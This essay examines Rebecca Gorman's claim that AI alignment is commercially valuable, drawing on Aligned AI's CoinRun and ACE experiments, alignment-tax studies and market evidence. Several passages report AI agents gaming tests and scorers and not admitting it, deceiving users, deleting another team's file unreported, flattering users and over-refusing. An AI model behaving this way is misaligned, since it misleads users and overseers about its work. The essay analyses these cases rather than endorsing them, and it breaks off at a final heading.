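# Rebecca Gorman's case that alignment is commercially valuable and makes AI more capable

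## Who is Rebecca Gorman, and what does she argue?

Rebecca Gorman is the co-founder and chief executive of Aligned AI, a startup in Oxford, England, that develops methods for getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend. Researchers call this work alignment, and Gorman argues that it is valuable commercially as well as for safety. Businesses want AI that behaves as they intend in situations its developers did not foresee. A company that can provide this improves its customers' products and can, in principle, charge for it. By this reasoning, alignment is part of making an AI system good at its job, and the common view of safety as an added expense is at best incomplete.

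### From a talk on human wants to a company

Gorman came to AI through business. In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Dejargonizer, she said she had built her first AI system more than twenty years earlier, as a business student. People in her field built these systems to make predictions and decisions that would increase a firm's value. She also took a degree in philosophy, but she said her interest in AI came from data science and from the limits that follow from how the technology works.

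Aligned AI grew out of Gorman's collaboration with Stuart Armstrong, its chief technology officer. Armstrong had spent a decade designing safe AI systems at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his AI Speakers Agency biography, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*. Lev-Ram (2023) reported in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, for Fortune, that the two met when Armstrong gave a talk on a subject that Gorman called controversial and dear to them both. Armstrong argued that an AI will misjudge what a person wants if its only evidence is that person's behaviour.

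Suppose someone loses a game of chess to a child. They may have wanted to win and played badly, or they may have skilfully let the child win. Because the moves are consistent with both, an observer who wants to infer the player's wishes has to add assumptions about how people make mistakes, and a machine can't learn those assumptions from the moves alone. Gorman kept working on the difference between what people do and what they want. In August 2023, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman recommended in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the European Union's AI law should cover preferences as well as behaviour, because each influences the other. A system that learns from people's clicks may therefore change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

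Aligned AI launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose alongside profit, according to *Aligned AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Armstrong's agency biography dates the co-founding to 2021, so the founders had probably begun before they announced the company. They first called their approach value extrapolation and later concept extrapolation. It aims to safely extend the concepts a system learned in training to situations that its training did not contain. The company's proprietary method for this is ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. On a December 2023 podcast, London Futurists' *Aligning AI, before it's too late*, Gorman discussed two other tools, faAIr and EquitAI, which measure and reduce gender bias in language models.

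Gorman describes how the business began in an undated interview, EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*. She started from the view that AI had become more dangerous over twenty years and that this had to change. She then asked how to make it safer and how to bring the technology to market "in a way that makes sense for a commercial venture". The business case was therefore a way of getting a remedy into use. In Armstrong's *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, the company's March 2022 question session on the same forum, Gorman presented the firm as a way to reach AI developers beyond the largest laboratories.

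### The robot and the cup

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers, its users or humanity intend. Because those parties can disagree, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter on the history of AI safety research, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity. Gorman speaks more broadly of alignment with human values, but she does not propose a list of them. On The Dejargonizer, she complained that the AI of 2023 could not reliably follow any set of values because it lacked the concepts in which people express them. For example, an instruction not to harm a human is of little use if the system cannot reliably tell what a human is.

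Capability is how well a system can achieve goals, whatever those goals are. The difference between capability and alignment is clearest when a machine has to work outside the setting where it learned. Gorman gave an example in September 2023 to Kahn (2023), who was reporting for Fortune on the company's claim of an advance in AI safety. She said that a robot that had learned to pick up a cup in a simulator should ideally be able to pick up cups of other sizes and shapes, in other rooms and other light, without retraining. A system's generalisation is how it behaves in situations that differ from its training.

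In a real kitchen, that robot may lose its grip on a wide mug and break it, which is a failure of capability. A robot with an excellent grip could still fail if the cup in its simulation always stood at the left end of the counter. Training would then have rewarded "lift the cup" and "lift whatever stands on the left" equally, so in the kitchen the robot may go to the left end and skilfully lift a pan of hot oil. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A stronger arm would make this problem worse, so the connection between alignment and better products needs an argument.

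The alignment tax is the performance, time or money that someone gives up to make a system aligned. If a robot stops to ask its owner about every unfamiliar object, the tax is the owner's time. The tax can also be negative. For example, a robot that can find a cup in any kitchen saves its maker the expense of retraining it for each one. Gorman argues that for many commercial systems the tax is small or negative.

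### The argument step by step

Gorman has made her case piecemeal, in interviews, and the arrangement below is a reconstruction:

1. AI systems in use meet situations that their training did not cover. On The Dejargonizer in 2023, Gorman explained that AI seems to work because it operates in constrained settings that look much like its training data.
2. Failures in those situations cost companies money. In January 2024 she told Smith (2024), in *AI has a trust problem*, an article for the startup news site Sifted, that seven in ten models built for commercial use never reach the market, and that models "break when they encounter the real world".
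3. Systems that carry the intended concepts and goals into new situations avoid many of these failures. In the 2023 podcast interview she said that more robust concepts, closer to a human being's, allow a system to behave safely in a larger variety of situations.
4. The same work therefore makes AI safer and serves the customer. In August 2023 Lev-Ram reported Gorman's belief that technology with more safety guardrails would reduce the cost and time of deploying AI models.

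The claim about unfamiliar situations is the best supported of the four, and Gorman's examples show why ordinary testing can miss the problem. A driving system that treated everything red as a stop sign would seem to work perfectly as long as stop signs were the only red things it encountered, but it would halt when a pedestrian walked by in a red jacket. She also gave medical examples. One system trained to recognise skin cancer learned to look for a ruler, because doctors tend to photograph tumours with a ruler beside them and harmless moles without one. Another, meant to find collapsed lungs on X-rays, worked in the laboratory but failed in the field, because many of the training images showed patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest drain, and the drain was easier to spot than the collapsed lung.

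Most of these systems only sort images, so strictly speaking they have no goals to misgeneralise. What they share with the kitchen robot is the cause: the training data fitted two rules, and the system learned the one its developers did not mean. A wrong category turns into a wrong goal once a machine acts on it. (The company's best-known experiment, on a video game called CoinRun, deals with goals in the strict sense.)

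Her evidence on cost is weaker. The Sifted article gives no source for the seven-in-ten figure, and companies also abandon AI projects for reasons other than poor generalisation, such as weak demand or a cut budget. Gorman made the commercial point more convincingly in May 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Some small startups making headway on generative A.I.’s biggest challenges*, reported that Aligned AI's content filter had scored 97% on a test of problematic chatbot responses. Gorman replied that this might still be too low for many businesses, because a chatbot may hold hundreds of thousands of conversations. If a thousand of those conversations turned toxic, a filter that missed 3% would let thirty through, each a possible complaint or news story. In the March 2022 question session, the company identified the costs of such failures as public relations and legal settlements.

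Armstrong had made a similar commercial point in February 2022, when he announced the company in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*. He wrote that companies value algorithms that do not immediately misbehave in new situations, and that become conservative and ask for guidance when a case is ambiguous. In later interviews, Gorman described the same behaviour from the user's side, with a system that monitors itself, recognises when a situation is new, acts cautiously, and asks a human a question they can understand. In her example, the lung detector would have asked its developers whether the white blob with a line coming off it was what they meant by a collapsed lung. A practitioner could have answered no, which would have spared the hospital a useless product.

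Acting cautiously has drawbacks that affect whether the alignment tax is negative. Gorman's rule for a car is that if it might be seeing a pedestrian, it should assume it is until it knows more. Such a car will sometimes brake when no one is there, and she acknowledged in the same interview that an unnecessary stop can be dangerous if there are cars behind. The experts who answer the system's questions also cost money. Safer behaviour therefore makes a product cheaper only if the failures avoided would have cost more than the hesitation and the questions, and her interviews contain no figures for that comparison. Lev-Ram reported only a belief, in a short profile of a member of Fortune's own founders' forum.

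When the podcast's host asked about existential risk, Gorman's concern was a powerful AI that tries to follow human wishes but misunderstands them. She set aside the scenario of an AI that knows what people want and does not care, saying nobody had that problem in 2023, although she expects the methods that fix today's products to help with later dangers too. Her focus on misunderstanding makes the commercial argument easier, because a customer whose lung detector looks for drains has an obvious reason to want it fixed.

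### Useful, capable or profitable

The claim that alignment is valuable can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. Alignment might make an AI product more useful to its buyer. It might make AI more capable in general, for any goal. Or it might earn a profit for the seller. Any one of these could be true while the others were false, and Gorman's statements do not support them equally.

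She holds that alignment makes AI more useful to the customer. On The Dejargonizer she introduced the company as making AI "safer and therefore more usable", and later said that safety is what makes it possible to use new technologies at all. She summed up concept extrapolation as helping AI to do more of what it should and less of what it should not. These claims all concern performance at the task the user wants. For example, a lung detector that correctly finds lungs is better at its task but has gained no ability to do anything else.

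In her interviews, Gorman comes closest to claiming that alignment improves general capability when she discusses learning. She said that a child hears far less language than ChatGPT needed for its training, yet ends up understanding it better. She called AI in 2023 "very inefficient at learning" from its data, and compared it to a baby who takes a sibling's sweet, gets hit, and wonders whether the cause was the time of day or a shadow on the wall. A child who connects the blow with the sweet learns after two or three attempts, while one who keeps testing other explanations may need hundreds. If concept extrapolation brought that kind of improvement across the board, it would raise capability for bad goals as well as good ones. A robot that quickly grasps which object its owner means would be just as useful to a burglar. Gorman did not take the argument that far. AI Speakers Agency's promotional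 biography, *Rebecca Gorman*, describes the company's tools as increasing "AI safety and capability", but the wording is the agency's. The same biography presents her as warning against putting capability ahead of safety.

On profit, Gorman has stated an intention and reported some early encouragement. The EnSpire interview includes the commercial question but no answer to it. In August 2023 she told Lev-Ram that the company had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service", which is a sign of interest but not evidence of sales. Even if safer AI cuts the customer's costs, the supplier's profit depends on how much of the saving it can charge for, what the work costs, and whether the customer could get the same improvement from the developer of the underlying model.

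Gorman also doesn't seem to think that commercial incentives alone will solve alignment. In October 2023 she spoke for the motion in the Cambridge Union debate *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat* (2023). Two years later she started a podcast, Demystifying Technology (2025), where, according to its episode notes, she argued that technology companies deliberately obscure how their language models work and that governments have failed to enforce meaningful regulation. These views are compatible with believing that aligned products are worth more to buyers, but they are hard to combine with believing that the AI industry will supply such products if left to itself.

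## Does aligning an AI system make it more capable?

Aligned AI's best-known evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game that OpenAI researchers created in 2018 to test how AI systems cope with unfamiliar levels. The AI system playing the game, called an agent, starts at the left of the level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Touching lava or a monster ends the attempt. Software generates every level afresh, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

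In the original game the coin always sits at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in training. The same ambiguity caused the kitchen robot's mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places after training. Their agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this with ACE. Gorman was one of the paper's five authors.

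### The experiment

Their definition of goal misgeneralisation involves two rewards. Let R be the reward the designers intend (getting the coin) and R′ a different one (reaching the right-hand end). Let E be the training levels and E′ the new levels. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(R) is a policy that earns as much R as possible. The agent misgeneralises if there is some R′ for which:

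- on E, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- on E′, π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

In words, the agent acts throughout like a skilled pursuer of R′, and only the new levels reveal that it was not pursuing R.

The standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin on the right. The ACE agent also learned from levels of this kind and then went through four further steps:

1. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right, and stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
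2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin.
3. The agent either pursued the average of the two, which the team called the prudent version, or put one question to a person. The person would see two pictures, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and pick the correct one.
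4. With the coin chosen, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward.

The team then tested each agent on 50,000 new levels. As a baseline, they used a program that only moves or jumps to the right, which shows how often a player hits the coin by accident.

| Agent | Got the coin | Gain over baseline | Missed the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
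| Always goes right | 55.50% | – | 44.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 40.87% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 34.58% |
| ACE, with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 28.30% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the best result a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. The gain over the baseline did more than quadruple, but the number of coins collected rose by about 21%. ACE still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and the published results don't show how often the agent died on the way and how often it went somewhere else.

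Half of ACE's lead over the standard agent depended on the human answer. Kahn reported ACE's 72% score in Fortune without mentioning the human answer. He also described the 59% as the score of the previous best software, but in the experiment it was the score of the standard agent, which had no remedy for misgeneralisation.

There is good evidence that the goal really changed. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

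### How much does one game prove?

Unlike the standard agent, ACE practised on the new kind of level. That practice may have helped a little by itself, though it was only a two-thousandth as long as the standard agent's training. Giving a standard agent the same 100,000 steps of practice, with "go right" as its reward, would have shown whether practice alone helped, but Armstrong and colleagues report no such control.

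An easier remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a DeepMind team varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. Changing what training optimises may also help. Training usually maximises average reward, so rare kinds of level have little effect. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), researchers instead minimised the largest expected shortfall from the best possible score. They proved that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in their formal setting. Methods based on it did better in simple grid worlds, although training didn't always find the ideal policy.

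Moving the coin works if the developer knows in advance what will vary and can supply rewards for it. Gorman's customers often can't, so ACE would be useful to them. But ACE needed examples of the new situation, even if nobody had to label them, and a car has to respond correctly to the first jaywalker it meets. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with about 25 levels, and that the company wanted an agent to find the right goal the first time it encountered an unfamiliar situation.

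ACE was proprietary in 2023, so outsiders could not check how it worked. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) has since made one version public, for systems that sort images and text. Gorman is a co-author, Aligned AI provided part of the funding, and a patent is pending. The method trains several classifiers on the same labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples from the new setting on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. Someone with a few correct labels can then pick the classifier that has learned the intended concept.

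Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which the background usually gives away the kind of bird. Ordinary training classified 84.7% of the pictures correctly, and ACE 92.8%. On the hardest group, the scores were 51.1% and 70.9%. But the user has to set a minimum for how often the bird and background don't match, and with a lower setting ACE scored only 53.9% on the hardest group. Daniels and colleagues list this sensitivity as a basic limitation. The results extend the case beyond one game, though they concern image classification rather than an agent's goals.

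### More useful, or more capable?

The CoinRun result supports the claim that alignment makes a system more useful to the person who set the task. It provides little evidence about general capability, because the definition assumes that the agent keeps its skills on new levels and only its goal fails. The standard agent could already run, jump and avoid lava, and ACE directed those skills toward the coin. If the person had picked the picture of the right-hand wall, the same procedure would have trained the agent to run right more consistently.

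The method itself could serve any goal, since it is a procedure for finding the different rules that fit a set of data. Armstrong accepts this. In *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post, he wrote that "Alignment is itself a capability", because people will trust an aligned AI in more situations and give it more resources. He also thought it was probably impossible to build an ability that extends only values, because the same ability would extend a system's concepts of the physical world. One commenter expected his research to improve capabilities only a little.

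In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026), Armstrong argued that better generalisation of values improves generalisation about facts, with little benefit in the other direction. Scientists can discard a concept that stops being useful, as they did with vitalism, but an AI told to avoid human suffering has to keep the concept of suffering and extend it to cases nobody foresaw. The argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect.

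A reader of the company's CoinRun announcement had argued almost the opposite. The reader thought AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can do science reliably, and that science is largely a matter of noticing that two hypotheses fit the evidence and finding a way to tell them apart. If such an AI found a coin in the middle of a level, it would consider getting the coin and going right roughly equally likely to be the goal, then try each or ask someone. An AI that couldn't do this would be too weak to improve itself, and so less dangerous unless someone gave it weapons or it was exceptionally persuasive. If this is right, alignment would come with capability, and nobody would need to buy it separately.

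But the new CoinRun levels gave no reward, so the agent would have learned nothing by trying each goal. It would have had to ask, and an agent already trained to go right needs some reason to ask. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Help consistently improved the results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had started making mistakes. Asking this late is also a problem for the cautious, question-asking products Gorman describes.

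The difficulty remains in more capable systems. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested two models with strong scores on reasoning benchmarks and found them significantly worse at safety tasks than a model trained to reason about safety. A commenter on *Value generalisation 2* said that the evaluation group METR had failed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. The reader's argument requires a system both to work out what people want and to act on it, and these are separate abilities.

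### An agent that corrects itself

Armstrong later tried to take the human out of the correction. He wrote a small game called Humans, in which the player drills through obstacles so that people can escape off the right of the screen. A yellow score bar grows with each rescue. A second command blows people up, and a large yellow frowning face then covers the score bar to mark the mistake. The agent had to learn its reward from recordings of human play, and it mostly learned that yellow spreading across the score bar is good. It therefore blew everyone up, because the frowning face covered the bar in yellow.

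The agent then compared its own high-scoring moments with those in the recordings. A classifier could immediately tell them apart, which suggested that something had gone wrong. So the agent relabelled its own moments as low-scoring, learned a second reward from the enlarged data, and trained on that. It now drilled constantly, which saves nearly everyone, and had learned to do so without further human help.

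A reader who reran the code found that the correction had barely changed the underlying concept. The reward model's response to a growing bar with nobody saved was 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 after it, and it hardly responded to a rescue in which the bar stayed still. The agent behaved well because rescues and bar movements coincide in ordinary play. Adding a few dozen altered images, in which a rescue counted even though the bar did not move, reduced the response to the bar alone to 0.19. A customer who watched only the agent's behaviour would have seen a fixed product with or without those images.

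### The alignment tax in language models

Researchers can measure the effect more directly in language models by testing the same model before and after alignment training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J is the model's score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. A negative Δ means the score fell, which is an alignment tax.

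Many models do lose some capability in safety training, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how developers do the training. Safety examples usually contain reasoning written by people or by another model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers rewrote such examples to resemble the target model's own output. Compared with ordinary training, average reasoning accuracy improved by 30.2% with one set of safety data and 21.2% with another, while safety held up. The loss also tended to be larger when the training text differed more from what the model would normally produce. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from badly matched data, though reducing it doesn't show that alignment makes a model more capable than it was before.

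AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, has argued that alignment work often makes AI systems more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which it published in 2024, cited a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey measured only opinion, and researchers could disagree with that statement without believing that alignment often improves capabilities. In early 2025 the company listed ten studies in which, it argued, alignment techniques had also improved performance. Its main example was training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. The leading developers adopted this technique because it made their products better.

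The list is weaker than it looks because it includes work by Lin and colleagues on mitigating the alignment tax of this same training, and they assume that the tax exists. Other entries are methods for improving mathematical reasoning or a model's ability to criticise answers. One commenter, who liked the general idea, raised the deeper objection that OpenAI's method of having a model reason through a written safety policy controls its behaviour without giving it aligned goals, but thought developers could adapt such methods later. Another replied that this assumes a solution to deception and to a system's tendency to exploit whatever measure it is trained on.

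OpenAI has since run a better test. In June 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. One received only the standard mixture of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mixture with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

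They also compared the two models on ordinary capability:

| Test | Standard training | With beneficial traits | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

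The gains in science and software are clear, but the other two could be chance. These results are the best evidence here that alignment training can raise general capability. They go further than the CoinRun result because answering physics questions is useful for many goals. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that the training didn't damage capability. They ran a control that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the alignment and health improvements vanished. They don't report that control for the four capability tests, so the conversations might explain those gains better than the traits do. The model also refused more ordinary requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5%, which is a small drawback for users.

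The study partly answers the commenters' objection, because the team tried to train the good behaviour away. After further training on bad medical advice, the beneficial-trait model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the standard part of the beneficial-trait model's training may account for some of its resistance.

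Even if alignment work clearly makes today's models more useful, a safe transformative AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. One commenter, in *Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax”*, distinguished this extra difficulty from the effect of alignment work on an AI's usefulness. OpenAI compared two models it already knew how to build, so it did not measure the extra difficulty.

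## Will businesses pay for alignment, and can it fund a startup?

OpenAI trains and sells its own models, so it could use its result straight away, whereas Aligned AI had to find customers who would pay for alignment separately. In Armstrong's March 2022 question session, a forum user asked why the founders had chosen a business over a charity, and why companies would buy their product if governments did not regulate the problem it solved.

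Gorman replied that the idea came from her research with Armstrong. She would ask him how alignment methods would get into the AI systems people were building, and he would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build them in. She would then ask, "But what about everybody else?" The company was their answer to that question. If a research group only publishes a method, every developer has to find, understand and adapt it, whereas a company with a product to sell has a reason to do that work for them.

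She also wanted to hire people who would otherwise be "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating part of the salary. A safety company could let them earn the money while working on the problem. But it would have to pay nearly as much as other employers, so this advantage depends on sales or generous investors.

### Does the bridge comparison hold?

Gorman compared the planned product to the computer-aided design software that engineers use for skyscrapers and bridges. She called such software "useful even without regulations", because engineers don't want their structures to collapse. By the same reasoning, AI developers would buy tools that help them avoid expensive failures.

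The comparison works best when the buyer bears the cost of a failure. If failures cost L a year in total, a company bears a share s of that cost, and a tool prevents a fraction r of the failures, the tool is worth r × s × L a year to the company. For example, a tool that prevents half of $1 million in yearly losses saves $500,000 in total, but a company that bears a fifth of the losses saves only $100,000 and has no financial reason to pay more than that.

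For the owner of a bridge, s is high, because a collapse destroys the owner's property. For AI, s varies a great deal. A firm whose lung detector fails in hospitals loses its sales. But when an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018, Uber bore only the losses that courts, regulators and bad publicity could impose. According to Kahn, the training data had shown pedestrians only in crosswalks, and the software had learned to identify crosswalks. Gorman's examples of losses a company might face were publicity and legal settlements, and companies settle because the law lets injured people sue. Her product might sell without special rules for AI, but it would still depend on liability law.

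A buyer also has to believe that r is large. Engineers can check design software against well-understood physics and measured loads, but an alignment tool has to work in situations nobody has listed. A reader of *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI* asked how the founders would know they had solved the problem. The reply was that they would rely on understanding how the algorithm works and proving theorems about it, not just on its behaviour. Customers could not do the same with ACE while it was proprietary.

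Customers can't rely on asking the AI either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (The Next Web, July 2026) covers tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks, and every model sometimes took shortcuts that the rules banned. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Most models did not admit it afterwards. CyberScoop reported that the institute also found cheating was unrelated to capability, so a high score on ordinary tests would not have helped a buyer choose a model that cheats less. If buyers can't recognise the better-aligned product, its maker will struggle to charge more for it.

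Gorman also acknowledged another difference, which is that structural engineers had a mature science before they had software. Aligned AI was starting with research, which she compared to working out the principles for taller safe skyscrapers and longer safe bridges. The company therefore had to pay for this research before it could build the results into a product and sell it.

### What Aligned AI built and raised

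Aligned AI has announced at least six tools or services, which do quite different things. Its press release on the CoinRun result, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, covers the first four in the table. In January 2024 Smith described an add-on for other companies' models, and Aligned AI (2025) announced AI Chaperones on its social media feed.

| Tool | What it does | Type |
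|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter (2022) | Checks requests to ChatGPT for attempts to get round its safeguards | Restricts |
| faAIr (by 2023) | Measures and ranks gender bias in language models | Measures |
| EquitAI (by 2023) | Constrains a language model to write text without gender bias | Restricts |
| ACE (2023) | Finds the different goals or concepts that fit the training data | Improves generalisation |
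| Add-on for existing models (2024) | Uses people's live feedback to extend a model's concepts | Improves generalisation |
| AI Chaperones (2025) | Detects and tries to prevent one-sided emotional attachment to chatbots | Restricts |

Gorman's argument is mainly about generalisation, so a sale of ACE or the add-on would support it most directly. A customer might buy EquitAI just to avoid embarrassing text, and that wouldn't make the underlying model any better at handling new situations. The types can overlap, though. Kahn reported that ACE had also done well on a test for detecting toxic language, and a filter that generalises well will catch more.

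Some of these tools were unlikely to make much money by themselves. The company released the prompt filter as open source. In September 2023, EquitAI and faAIr won a CogX prize for reducing algorithmic bias, but this recognition didn't amount to revenue. AI Chaperones has the problem of the small s, because a company that runs a companion chatbot may profit from the attachment that the tool is meant to prevent. Parents might value the tool more, but they don't run the chatbot.

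In September 2023 Kahn reported that Aligned AI had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million from angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies. The investors so received about 3% of the company. If an employee costs $150,000 a year, the money would pay five people for slightly less than a year. The valuation reflects the company's prospects and is weak evidence of its sales.

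Gorman had told Lev-Ram a month earlier that Aligned AI had more sales inquiries than it could handle. Strong demand or a very small team could explain that, and both probably contributed. Neither Lev-Ram nor Kahn named a paying customer or gave a revenue figure in these articles. Latka, a database of company finances, has no revenue or customer numbers for Aligned AI, but it also lists no funding, so it evidently missed the 2023 round. Its missing figures are therefore weak evidence that the company had no sales. The company was still posting in November 2025, when it promoted Gorman's new podcast.

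Aligned AI's commercial plan seems to have changed. Lev-Ram wrote in August 2023 that Gorman's team was building an alternative to OpenAI, a model with concepts that correspond to human ones. Five months later Smith described a system that works with other developers' existing models. Aligned AI had raised far too little money to build a rival to OpenAI, but to provide an add-on it needs the cooperation of whoever controls the model.

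### Is alignment worth money?

Gorman's claim that seven in ten commercial models never reach the market is uncertain, because the company's press release also counts models that "face prolonged production and testing time" in the 70%. Delays are expensive, but a delayed product can still earn money, so the press release implies smaller losses than her claim does.

Demand for reliability also depends on the job. Ken Cassar, who runs Umnai, another startup working on trustworthy AI, told Smith that 85% accuracy would be brilliant for recommending shoes but no good for landing aeroplanes. Connor Leahy, the founder of the safety startup Conjecture, said corporations want automation that is reliable, auditable and possible to debug. Both men were selling this kind of AI, so their remarks are evidence of what suppliers expected to sell.

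Better evidence comes from actual users in OpenAI's early history. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described how the company turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 was good at continuing text but often failed to do what the user wanted. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang. OpenAI trained InstructGPT first on tens of thousands of human-written answers, then on human feedback.

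Reviewers and trial customers much preferred InstructGPT, although it did slightly worse on some academic tests. According to Kahn, it was also less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. OpenAI made it the default for all customers. This strongly supports the claim that alignment makes a product more useful, and it shows that usefulness can rise while some measured capabilities fall. But the preference data came from OpenAI itself, and Kahn gave no figures for what customers would pay. InstructGPT also followed instructions so well that someone could easily have taught it to be more racist or sexist.

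David Dalrymple, who recently left his post as director of Safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA, made a broader argument about the market in 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He thinks a language model's good and bad traits are linked. Training a model to write insecure code, for example, can lead it to praise Hitler when someone asks about politics. Rewarding a model only for passing tests can teach it to deceive, because deception is sometimes a way to pass. Dalrymple believes this happened to OpenAI's o3, which he called a "pathological liar". He argues that developers have to limit this kind of training because the damage shows up across the model's whole behaviour and "a misaligned product doesn't sell".

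Dalrymple offered no sales figures, and OpenAI did put o3 on the market. His argument also depends on customers noticing the misalignment. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, was not so sure of the argument. He imagined an agent that could do three months of work from one instruction but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of actively working against its user. Nearly every customer would be satisfied with it. Dalrymple accepted that AI might be heading this way, and suggested having many agents check one another so that a single defector could do little harm.

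Customers may want some dishonesty. Labenz pointed out that someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate would not want it to reveal that they have no other offers. He also described business simulations by Andon Labs in which Claude used ruthless tactics, while GPT avoided them and perhaps made slightly less money. If real businesses work the same way, the customer gains from the bad behaviour while a supplier or competitor loses. Dalrymple replied that AI agents will be productive enough to do well without lying. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but a single firm could still earn more by cheating.

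### What is already on the market

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which makes it possible to compare models available to customers. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times.

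| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple claim that misaligned products don't sell, since developers have released models that cheat in more than half of the runs. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it, but the person who gave the instruction might have been completely satisfied.

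But Gray Swan measured cheating, not sales, so we can't tell from its results whether the worst models lost customers. Buyers had little independent information of this kind before December 2026, and may now start to use it. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, which also fits Dalrymple's view that developers have reasons to improve. The figure for Opus 5.5 is quite uncertain, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that does well on one test may also do badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they read, so a buyer who cares most about that danger might prefer them.

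Flattery is a harder case for Gorman, because customers may like being flattered. Critics of the market argument expect a chatbot that agrees with its users to earn more than one that makes them face uncomfortable facts. They give no sales data, but this is plausible for a product that people use for company or reassurance. They also point to social media firms, whose recommendation systems made a great deal of money while remaining opaque and, in the critics' view, harming society. Commercial pressure favours products that don't frighten customers or regulators, but those products can still be dangerous.

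### Can an independent supplier earn the money?

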